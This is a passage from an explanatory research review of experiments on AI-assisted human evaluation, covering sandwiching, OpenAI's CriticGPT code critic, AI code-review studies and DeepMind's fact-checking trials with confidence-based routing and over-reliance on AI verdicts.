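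The pattern also makes uplift harder to measure. On accuracy, raters who had previously seen critiques but were now working without them still showed about three-quarters of the difference between raters with critiques and raters who had never seen any. An experiment that uses such people as its unaided group will underestimate how much the critic has changed their judgments.

Bulian and colleagues also found that raters gave higher marks when they considered a critique unhelpful, and infer that raters did not follow the critic blindly. But a rater convinced by a mistaken critique would probably also call it helpful and give a low mark, so the same pattern could appear even if critiques misled raters. The researchers acknowledge this risk, which Jain and colleagues tested directly in their 2025 fact-checking trials. The climate study did not ask people to choose between two answers, so it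 does not help settle whether critiques improve preferences.

### Sandwiching

Researchers can know what evaluators should find by planting flaws, or by choosing a task that experts can do but the evaluators cannot. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments of the second kind, called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from experts or from anything experts have written. Experts then judge how well the non-experts did.

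Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model may have absorbed more medical research than any one doctor has read, along with much outdated or false information. The non-experts would have to get sound advice from it without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. This setup imitates a future in which models know more than anyone who checks them, except that experts can point out the mistakes afterwards.

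In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version at Anthropic. Existing answer keys replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. They answered 100 multiple-choice questions from one of two sets, MMLU or QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY tests how well people understand stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five minutes per question. The model was often wrong, so participants had to decide when to believe it. They could ask it the same question several times or probe it for inconsistencies.

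On both sets, people with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. This meets the standard for complementarity and goes against the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found in earlier experiments, where people and AI together usually did worse than the AI alone if the AI was better than the people.

Conversation may have made the difference, because a person talking with a model can use a fact from it to reach an answer that neither would have given alone. Xu and colleagues instead combined finished answers from people and GPT-5-mini according to each side's confidence. This method could only choose between existing answers, and it gained almost nothing over the model alone.

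However, the sample was very small. Five people worked on each question set, and the researchers excluded one from each analysis because that person scored far above the others without help and also beat the model. On MMLU, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four. These exclusions fit the design, which requires participants who know less than the model, but they leave four people per task, and the results don't show whether stronger evaluators would benefit from help. Participants were also answering questions rather than criticising a given answer, so the gain may not carry over to evaluating long pieces of work.

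Other experiments in this setting had models argue for and against an answer in front of a person, and Bulian and colleagues describe the results as mixed. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey, points to the more basic difficulty of verifying that scalable oversight has worked, since it is meant for tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

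Sandwiching avoids this difficulty only while experts remain better than the model. By early 2025, the best models had matched or passed the hired experts on several of the FindTheFlaws datasets. Researchers can still test assistance on such tasks if they have another source of correct answers. Saunders and colleagues suggested moving to tasks with more objective answers, such as programming, and McAleese and colleagues did so with CriticGPT, a critic of model-written code.

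## CriticGPT: finding bugs in model-written code

CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to point out mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues compared its criticism with that of paid human reviewers working alone and reviewers who started from its comments. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than reviewers working alone. Reviewers who started from its comments were more thorough than those working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT by itself. They also invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did.

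CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques, through RLHF, whereas the 2022 critic of summaries learned to imitate critiques that people wrote. CriticGPT could therefore learn to point out problems that its raters would not have found themselves but could recognise once they saw them.

In one example, a user wanted a function that opened files only if they were inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT objected that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check, and suggested a safer function. It also overstated how serious some of the code's other weaknesses were.

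### How contractors planted and rated bugs

The code came from tasks in ChatGPT's training pipeline, and the researchers kept answers that were at least half Python. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into an answer, then described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. In one case, the original program made a list of separate empty lists. The altered program repeated a single empty list, so adding an item to one entry added it to all of them.

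The contractors could run an AI critic on the altered code, and the researchers asked them to confirm that it missed each bug in at least one of three tries. This rule lets through many bugs that the critic usually catches. For example, a critic that catches a bug 70% of the time will miss it at least once in three tries about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). The researchers did not strictly enforce the rule, but they report that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the critic twice during the work, and for much of the data, the contractors tested their bugs against an early CriticGPT.

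The contractor who had planted a bug then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one that was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it named the planted bug, its thoroughness and accuracy, and its overall quality.

Critiques were much easier to rate when the rater already knew the bug. With ordinary code, a rater has to check unfamiliar claims and also notice what a critique has left out, which is the skill the critic is supposed to provide. Critics that McAleese and colleagues trained only on unaltered code did far worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect this was because raters disagreed too much about the critiques. The final training data included about 7,300 altered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones, judging by the paper's token counts.

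The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

### Searching for a longer critique

To control the trade-off between recall and precision without retraining the model, McAleese and colleagues added a search that generates 28 critiques of each answer and keeps the one with the highest value of

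reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage quoted from the code, so the number of quoted passages measures how many points the critique makes. Suppose one critique quotes two passages and has a reward score of 1.0, while another quotes five and scores 0.7. Adding a length modifier of 0.05 per quoted passage gives totals of 1.10 and 0.95, so the shorter critique ranks higher. If the modifier is 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.7, and the longer one ranks higher.

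The search builds critiques one comment at a time:

1. The program forces the model to begin by quoting some of the code, and samples four different openings.
2. The reward model picks the best two.
3. The program makes the model quote another passage and samples four continuations of each, which gives eight longer critiques. The reward model again picks the best two.
4. The program repeats step 3 twice more.

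The first round produces 4 critiques and the next three produce 8 each, making 28. The paper's formula for the total is *n* × [*k* × (*d* − 1) + 1], where *n* is the number of continuations (here 4), *k* the number of critiques kept (2) and *d* the number of rounds (4). The final choice is among all 28, so it can still be a short critique from an early round. The researchers tried four length modifiers, which gave critiques with two to five quoted passages on average. For their main results, they used the setting that averaged four.

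### People, the critic and the two together

The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique. They could turn down tasks but did so only 4% of the time. Assisted reviewers started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in, and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but added new ones less often.

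McAleese and colleagues evaluated critiques of two sets of buggy code. One set contained planted bugs held back from training, and the other contained natural ChatGPT bugs that a contractor had already noticed during ordinary labelling. Other contractors rated the critiques without knowing who or what had written them, but they were given a description of the known bug.

#### Bugs caught

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The paper shows these rates in a bar chart without printed values, but judging by the scale of a second chart, the rates for all the models are between 60% and 90%. Neither chart includes assisted reviewers, so the evidence on them comes from ratings of their critiques.

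The researchers read some of the human critiques to find out why people did so badly. They thought the main reason was that unaided contractors made fewer comments. The second was a lack of specialist knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and the third was the difficulty of the bugs. If they were right, assistance may help partly by giving people a longer list to start from. The researchers could have measured this effect by asking another group of unaided contractors to list at least four possible problems.

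#### Thoroughness and invented problems

A critique counted as comprehensive if the rater thought it left out no clear and severe problem. On both planted and natural bugs, reviewers assisted by CriticGPT wrote comprehensive critiques substantially more often than unaided reviewers, but not more often than CriticGPT alone.

The order was different for nitpicks and invented problems. Critiques by unaided people contained by far the fewest, those by people assisted by CriticGPT contained more, CriticGPT's own contained more still, and ChatGPT's contained the most. The assisted people thus seem to have improved CriticGPT's critiques mainly by deleting bad comments.

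Shortening CriticGPT's critiques would also remove some bad comments, but it would remove some good ones too, so the researchers compared the teams with CriticGPT alone at each length setting. On natural bugs, the teams had a better combination of thoroughness and accuracy than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. This shows only limited complementarity, because CriticGPT alone was at least as thorough as the teams, and people alone were more accurate than the teams.

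#### Which critique raters preferred

| Comparison, on natural bugs | Share preferring the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT or unaided reviewers | 62.8% | 60.5% to 65.1% |
| Assisted or unaided reviewers | 60.4% | 58.0% to 62.8% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6% to 65.8% |

Accounts of the study use the figure 63% for two different comparisons. The paper's abstract uses it for how often raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), uses it for how often they preferred CriticGPT to ChatGPT, and a news report in The Decoder repeated this. Both are correct, because the two results (first and third rows) round to 63%.

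A second contractor preferred the assisted reviewer's critique over an unassisted reviewer's about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. heise online's *CriticGPT* incorrectly reported that people who used the critic performed 60% better.

The intervals in the table are about half as wide as 95% intervals. The 95% intervals are roughly 58% to 67% for CriticGPT against unaided reviewers and 56% to 65% for assisted reviewers against unaided reviewers. Both are clearly above 50%, but the results give no sign that raters preferred assisted reviewers' critiques to CriticGPT's own. On planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

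### Answers once rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of it was not code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, second reviewers who saw no critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

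The 24% covers only the "flawless" answers that the critic criticised, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. The paper does not give the share that the critic criticised. If it criticised 250 out of 1,000, reviewers would mark down 60 (24% of 250), the same number as an unaided second look at all 1,000 (6% of 1,000). The critic would then have saved three-quarters of the reviewing work without increasing the number of errors found. If it criticised 800, reviewers would mark down 192, more than three times as many.

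Having a third group review the criticised answers without the critiques would have separated the critic's skill at choosing answers from its effect on the reviewers' judgment. Some of the 24% may also be mistakes, because nobody checked whether the reviewers were right to accept the critiques. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that trainers sometimes label answers wrongly after seeing a problem the critic invented.

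### Training a critic compared with building a bigger model

To see how much specialised training helped, the researchers trained critics of several sizes, with pre-training compute ranging from a tiny fraction of GPT-4's to the full amount. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Larger models missed fewer planted bugs, and models trained as critics missed fewer than ordinary ChatGPT models of the same size. The researchers extended the trend and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT, even when CriticGPT did not use the search.

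The estimate is an extrapolation to models far larger than any the researchers tested, and it applies only to planted bugs like those in CriticGPT's training data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search was sometimes less thorough than the ChatGPT then in use, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. ChatGPT had also had more training. CriticGPT was both more thorough and more accurate on natural bugs than a ChatGPT model trained on a similar budget. The training therefore helped with natural bugs too, but there is no reason to think it was worth a factor of 30 on them.

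They also trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. In the tenth of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time. This is almost the reverse of the finding by Saunders and colleagues that models can detect flaws they don't state. A classifier's verdict is therefore an unreliable measure of what a model of that kind could find.

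### How well the tests represent real evaluation

A person had already found every natural bug in the test, so the test left out bugs that people tend to miss. Contractors chose the planted bugs partly because an AI critic sometimes missed them. That should have put the models at a disadvantage, yet their lead over people was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. The planted bugs were also more severe on average. Neither set shows how often people and critics miss the bugs that ChatGPT makes in ordinary use.

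Every program in both sets had a known bug, so the tests also don't show how critics or assisted people review correct code. Four comments on a program with a serious bug may be a useful review, but on a correct program all four would be nitpicks or invented problems.

McAleese and colleagues write that some people could surely outperform the models, and claim only that their contractors are typical of those who label OpenAI's training data. This is the right comparison for RLHF, since these contractors' judgments train the model. It gives little evidence of how the models would compare with a security specialist or a developer who has worked on the same program for years.

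People from the same pool also rated the critiques. They agreed well on whether a critique named the known bug, but less well on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. When they had no description of a known bug, they often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. A rater who cannot find a bug may also fail to notice that a critique missed it, or may accept an invented problem that sounds expert. The results on known bugs are therefore more reliable than the results on thoroughness and invented problems, and the case for human-AI teams depends on the less reliable results.

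The programs were short. Altered answers in the training data averaged about 400 tokens, and 95% had 660 or fewer. None required the reviewer to look through several files, and the study did not investigate bugs spread across many lines.

The study also did not test what matters most for training, which is whether critic-assisted labels produce a better model. Training models with and without those labels was too expensive, so McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs leads to better training data and therefore a better model. They point out that this assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases but introduce new ones. A reward model would readily learn a mistake that every reviewer copied from the same critic.

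### Choosing the program that works

One experiment directly measured whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers. Contractors were given two ChatGPT solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. Some also saw one AI critique of each solution.

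The critiques produced a small improvement that could easily have been due to chance. The researchers sampled ChatGPT many times to get a working solution to such hard problems but sampled only one critique per solution, and they suspect that the critic had too little computing time to spot the bugs. They also used an early version of the critic, without the search. A stronger critic might have done better, but this is the second experiment, after the one on summaries, in which critiques helped people find flaws without clearly helping them compare answers.

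### Professional developers with a GPT-4 review

No later study repeats the comparison between people, CriticGPT and the two together. The closest test of assisted reviewers, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), had a less encouraging result. In it, 29 developers with a median of ten years' programming experience reviewed small Java and Python programs containing 48 planted issues. Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions. They worked unaided in one, started from a GPT-4 review in another, and in the third started from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as AI-generated. The analysis covered 24 reviews in each condition.

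| | Unaided | With GPT-4's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review, average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews raised 8.8 issues on average, and the developers kept 7.1 of them. The reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who started from them added few others. GPT-4's additional findings were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated their seriousness at 1.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted issues. Assisted developers also concentrated on the lines the review mentioned, while unaided developers looked in more varied places.

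Neither kind of automated review saved time. Even with the complete list, developers had to work out what each comment meant and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the developer has submitted their own comments.

This result is compatible with the CriticGPT result. In both experiments people kept much of what the model gave them and added relatively little, so the benefit depended on the quality of the model's review. CriticGPT found more bugs than the contractors, who benefited from its help. GPT-4 with a one-sentence prompt found slightly fewer planted issues than the developers, and its review did not improve their recall. When the list they were given was complete, the developers' recall was nearly perfect.

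The two experiments also tested different things. The programs in Tufano and colleagues' study were not written by a model, and most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, such as duplicated code, rather than wrong results. The study was also small. Its estimate of the effect of GPT-4's review is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from halving to doubling the odds of finding an issue. Someone who finds 50% of issues unaided might therefore find anywhere from about 33% to 66% with the review.

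Developers' opinions of AI reviews are a poor measure of whether the reviews help them find bugs. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found in a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, that developers generally preferred to have the AI's review at the start rather than ask for help as they went, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. In Tufano and colleagues' study, developers accepted most of GPT-4's comments but found no more of the planted issues than developers who reviewed without them.

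### A reviewer that people will use

In 2024 OpenAI planned to use critics like CriticGPT when labelling training data. Trębacz, who had worked on CriticGPT, later helped build a code reviewer for working programmers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. In tests on GPT-5, these abilities increased the number of serious problems found and reduced false alarms.

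The reviewer deliberately reports fewer problems than it could, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. The researchers want each comment to have a positive expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment about a bug that would take up 30 minutes later is worth making if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. For a problem that would take up only 6 minutes, the chance has to be at least 91%. This explains why a longer list of minor issues, like the one GPT-4 gave the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study, can make a review less useful.

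Trębacz and colleagues balance catching bugs against raising false alarms differently for models in training. Many false alarms are acceptable from an automatic check there, because no person has to read them. A critic tuned for labelling may therefore be unsuitable for everyday review, and vice versa.

When the newer reviewer comments on a proposed change, the programmer edits the code in response 52.7% of the time. The rate is 46% for changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding model, and 53% for changes written by people. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a larger share of the bugs in human-written code. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so the model may have trouble finding its own mistakes, but the bugs in the two kinds of code may also differ in difficulty.

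These figures come from the tool's developer, and there is no comparison group that worked without the tool. A code change made after a comment is better evidence than a rating that the comment was right, but it isn't proof. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes have later needed bug fixes, but they warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Reviewers' comments and real bugs in 2026

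*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection of code, partly because their success rate on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from about 1.7% for an early GPT-4 system to over 70% by late 2025. But the problems in SWE-bench have already been reported, while a code reviewer has to find new ones. As with mathematical proofs, agents that write code well may not be equally good at judging it.

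Studies of code review report very different numbers, largely because they define success differently. Several use human reviewers' comments as the standard. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared ChatGPT with people on 179 pull requests (proposed code changes). ChatGPT made only 10% of the suggestions that people made, but about 40% of the additional issues it raised were meaningful. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that current agents, including Claude Code and Codex, identified about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.

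Agents can have low agreement with human reviewers without missing bugs, because reviewers also comment on style and design, and an agent gets no credit for a real bug that the reviewer overlooked. Still, developers' reactions suggest that people's comments are more useful on average. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), projects adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for human reviewers' suggestions. Human reviewers also exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

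Two benchmarks use confirmed bugs instead. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which has 584 known defects, the best agents found about a third and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Agents did much better in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark has 1,000 changes to open-source software. Each change contains a natural bug that people later confirmed and fixed. An agent reviews the change without being told that it contains a bug, and succeeds if one of its first five comments identifies the bug.

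The best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. One built on Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. The benchmark includes the kind of code that McAleese and colleagues left out, with many files and bugs whose causes are far apart. Agents did worse on those bugs and on large changes. They also scored up to 25.5 points lower on 800 changes to private company code. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that take more knowledge of the project to recognise. The models may also have seen some of the open-source code in training, but not the private code.

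Human reviewers noticed half of the 1,000 bugs before the project accepted the change, and the Claude Opus 5 agent found 79.6% of these. People found the other half only after acceptance, and the agent found 64.2% of those. The benchmark has no comparable human score, because the original reviewers by definition caught all of the first half and none of the second.

People and agents miss different bugs. The original reviewers would have caught about 320 of the 500 bugs they missed if they had also had the agent's comments and recognised the correct ones. But they would have had to read the agent's other comments too, including those on changes with no bug, and the benchmark does not count false alarms. They might also have missed some of the bugs they found alone, since the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment searched less widely once they had an automated review.

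## Fact-checking with an AI assistant

Help from an AI can narrow a person's own search. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two ways of using that help while still drawing on people's judgment. They let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and used people's verdicts for the rest. They also varied how much of the AI's work those people saw, from a list of web pages to a full argument with a verdict.

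People and the AI together scored higher than either did alone. Dividing the cases by confidence improved the score whenever the researchers tried it. Showing people the AI's work had mixed effects, and some displays made people less accurate.

### The sentences and the evaluators

The team used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. In an example from the paper, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." Raters could read the whole answer, which makes clear that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen. Three people trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the team used the majority label.

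The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Raters took a tutorial and had to pass a short quiz before working in one-hour sessions.

The scoring put raters at a slight disadvantage. They could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, and the last three all counted as "inaccurate". If a rater said they couldn't judge a sentence, it was scored as a wrong answer. The AI never lost points this way because it always answered "accurate" or "inaccurate".

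The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on fact-checks written by people. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence. Its final answer was the most common verdict from 50 attempts, excluding the attempts that failed a format check (about a third).

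Individual raters matched the labels 75.1% of the time, their majority vote 80.6% and the AI 87.7%. An appendix to the paper gives the majority vote as 84.7%, which is still below the AI's rate.

### Routing by confidence

The share of valid attempts that reached the most common verdict served as a measure of the AI's confidence. If the AI judges a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 valid attempts and inaccurate in the other 13, its answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. With only two possible verdicts, confidence cannot fall below 0.5.

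Routing by confidence uses the AI's verdict when its confidence is above a chosen threshold and people's majority vote otherwise. At a threshold of 0.62, people decided 280 of the 1,918 sentences and the AI decided the other 1,638. The percentages in this table for those 1,638 sentences are derived from the totals.

| | The 280 uncertain sentences | The other 1,638 | All 1,918 |
|---|---|---|---|
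| AI | 60.5% | about 92% | 87.7% |
| People, majority vote | 71.3% | about 82% | 80.6% |
| Routing by confidence | 71.3% (people) | about 92% (AI) | 89.3% |

People were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on the 280 uncertain sentences. They judged about 30 more of these sentences correctly (280 × 0.108), which is 1.6% of the full set and accounts for the whole rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. If the researchers had given people 280 random sentences instead, overall accuracy would have dropped by about a point, because people were less accurate than the AI on the full set.

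Routing could not have raised the total much further at this threshold. The AI made about 236 errors, 111 of them on the uncertain sentences. The other 125 were on sentences it was more confident about, so people's votes on them didn't count. Even if people had judged all 280 uncertain sentences correctly, the total would have reached only 93.5%.

Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to two conditions. The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy, and people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences where the AI was unsure. Both conditions are needed. The similar method that Xu and colleagues tried produced almost no gain in a test where people were seldom right when the model was wrong.

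Judges with similar accuracy can differ in how useful their confidence is. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence, and the researchers looked for the rule that sent the fewest cases to a clinician while still meeting a reliability target. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, but to meet the same target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%.

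The DeepMind researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave one of the best totals on the same sentences they used to report the gain, so routing might do a little worse on new sentences. This is probably a minor problem, since a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

Some of the labels may also be unreliable. Sentences on which the AI keeps changing its verdict may be hard for people to classify too, and the raters may match the labels on these partly because other people set them. The researchers read some of the labels and found them very accurate, but they don't report a separate check of the 280 uncertain sentences. A few dozen wrong labels among those could remove much of people's lead or increase it.

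### Ten conditions

The researchers then tested whether raters would do better on the uncertain sentences with the AI's help. This was not a foregone conclusion, because the AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences. They formed ten groups of raters, nine of which saw some part of the AI's work:

- Search results included the AI's queries, with links and short extracts from the pages it found.
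- Evidence was a shorter list of passages that the AI had selected. A program checked that each quotation was word for word. Raters who saw the evidence could also see the search results.
- Reasoning listed the claims in the sentence and explained how the evidence bore on each.
- The verdict was the AI's answer, "accurate" or "inaccurate".
- Confidence appeared as a word and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

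One group saw two arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. Each included evidence, reasoning and a verdict.

The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. "Helped" and "hurt" mark statistically significant differences from unaided raters. "Slightly higher" means the group scored above unaided raters, but the difference was not statistically significant.

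| What the AI showed | Accuracy | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unaided) | 67.3% | – | – |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | Helped | No clear effect |
| Evidence and reasoning | Slightly higher | Helped | No clear effect |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Slightly higher | Helped | No clear effect |
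| Verdict | Slightly higher | Helped | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Slightly higher | Helped | Hurt |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Helped | Hurt |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Slightly higher | Helped | Hurt |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only search results with evidence significantly improved the overall score, by 6 points from an unaided 67.3%. The statistical analysis uses this baseline, which is also consistent with the separate scores for sentences the AI got right and wrong. A caption in the paper gives the unaided score as 69.3%, which would make the gain 4 points.

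The gain could still be partly luck. If evidence had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 2.3% of the time (p = 0.023). But the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group. If none of the nine had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would give a result this extreme about 19% of the time. The evidence group also did significantly better than the group that saw the verdict with confidence and the group that saw opposed arguments, but not significantly better than the other assisted groups.

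### Following the AI when it is wrong

Most of the displays that included a verdict failed to raise overall accuracy because raters followed the AI when it was wrong as well as when it was right. Unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the uncertain sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict were right on 86% of the uncertain sentences that the AI got right. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies that they were right on only about 45% of those it got wrong.

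This display therefore added about 15 points where the AI was right and subtracted about 16 where it was wrong. With those effects, the display helps on average only if the AI is right on more than about 53% of sentences. The AI was right on 60.5%, so the overall gain was only 2.5 points.

Showing raters only the evidence, without reasoning or a verdict, helped less where the AI was right, raising accuracy to 79.3%. Where the AI was wrong, the evidence did no measurable harm, and raters scored 64.0%, slightly above the unaided group. Raters had to read the passages and reach their own conclusions, and a passage can be useful even if the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

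That possibility also makes over-reliance harder to measure. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, regardless of whether the material on the screen was sound. The AI may therefore have shown good evidence for some sentences it got wrong and poor evidence for some it got right. The assistant made these errors itself, whereas in experiments with professional reviewers, researchers have planted errors in the AI's advice.

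Warnings did not prevent over-reliance. The display told raters in several places that the AI's work could be misleading. Some raters also saw the AI's confidence, which was never above 62% on these sentences and so gave them a specific reason for doubt. But those who saw a verdict as well did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. Leaving out the verdict seems to have been much more effective than stating confidence honestly.

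Routing makes this problem worse because it gives people the sentences on which the AI's verdict is least reliable. The AI was wrong on about 40% of the uncertain sentences and 8% of the other 1,638. A display that encourages people to agree with the AI would be much more useful on those 1,638 sentences, but the AI alone was already more accurate than people on them. The researchers also tried using different displays at different levels of confidence and found no improvement over a single display.

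Showing raters opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but did not help them recognise the correct answer. In earlier studies that Jain and colleagues cite, debate helped people when the AI had information they lacked and gave little benefit otherwise, but the DeepMind raters could search the web themselves. The test also used a weak version of debate, because the team had not trained the model to argue both sides and each side spoke only once. Raters had twice as much text to read as with any other display, and the researchers think many may have stopped paying attention.

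#### Bonuses and time

Paying people for accuracy did not fix over-reliance either, although other research had found that bonuses reduce it. The researchers repeated three of the conditions with a bonus equal to an hour's pay for anyone who checked at least six sentences and got 80% of them right. Unaided raters' accuracy rose from about 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI got wrong, but only from 67.3% to 68.9% overall, and the overall gain could be chance. Raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict still did much worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong.

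With bonuses, the advantage of evidence shrank from 6 points to 3.5 (72.4% compared with 68.9%) and was no longer statistically significant. The first attempt to repeat the evidence result, in somewhat different conditions, therefore did not confirm it. The drop could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that bonuses made the evidence less useful.

Raters spent longer on each sentence with any of the displays than without one, and longest with search results alone. As with the code reviews, people needed time to read the AI's work as well as the material they were judging.

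### Practised raters

The researchers later ran another round of tests, open to everyone who had taken part before. Some raters had also done fact-checking tasks for other teams. Unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and their majority vote reached 85.8%. The AI still scored higher, at 87.7%.

On the uncertain sentences, practised individuals scored 74.1% unaided, compared with 67.3% for the earlier unaided group. The difference of nearly 7 points is slightly larger than the gain from evidence. The paper compares groups rather than following the same individuals, so some of the difference may exist because better raters were more likely to return.

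Showing evidence no longer made a significant difference to the accuracy of individual raters. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, reduced accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, though in the earlier test it had been slightly better than no help. Raters with better judgment lose more accuracy when they defer to the AI, and the AI's accuracy on these sentences was still 60.5%.

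Routing continued to work with these raters. The table gives totals for all 1,918 sentences when people's majority vote decided the 280 uncertain ones.

| Who judged the uncertain sentences | Total accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Practised raters, unaided | 90.3% |
| Practised raters with search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| Practised raters with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
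| Practised raters with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 88.9% |

People raised the total above the AI's own score whatever they were shown. Compared with leaving them unaided, showing them everything lowered the total by 1.4 points, or about 27 sentences, while showing them evidence raised it by 0.2 points, or about four sentences.

This comparison may understate how much evidence can help people who have never seen it. Participants could take part in more than one experiment, so some of the unaided raters had probably used the assistant before. In the climate study by Bulian and colleagues, people who had worked with AI critiques kept much of their changed standard after the critiques were removed. If raters here had learned from the assistant where to search or what to look for, the unaided group would share some of the benefit.

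### The rise from 89.3% to 91.3%

The study's highest total, 91.3%, came from a separate experiment between the test of ten conditions and the final round. People saw search results and evidence while judging the sentences the AI was uncertain about, and the researchers took the majority vote. The 2-point difference from the unaided raters' 89.3% may not be due to the evidence, because the unaided raters had worked in the first round, while the evidence experiment was open to everyone who had taken part since then.

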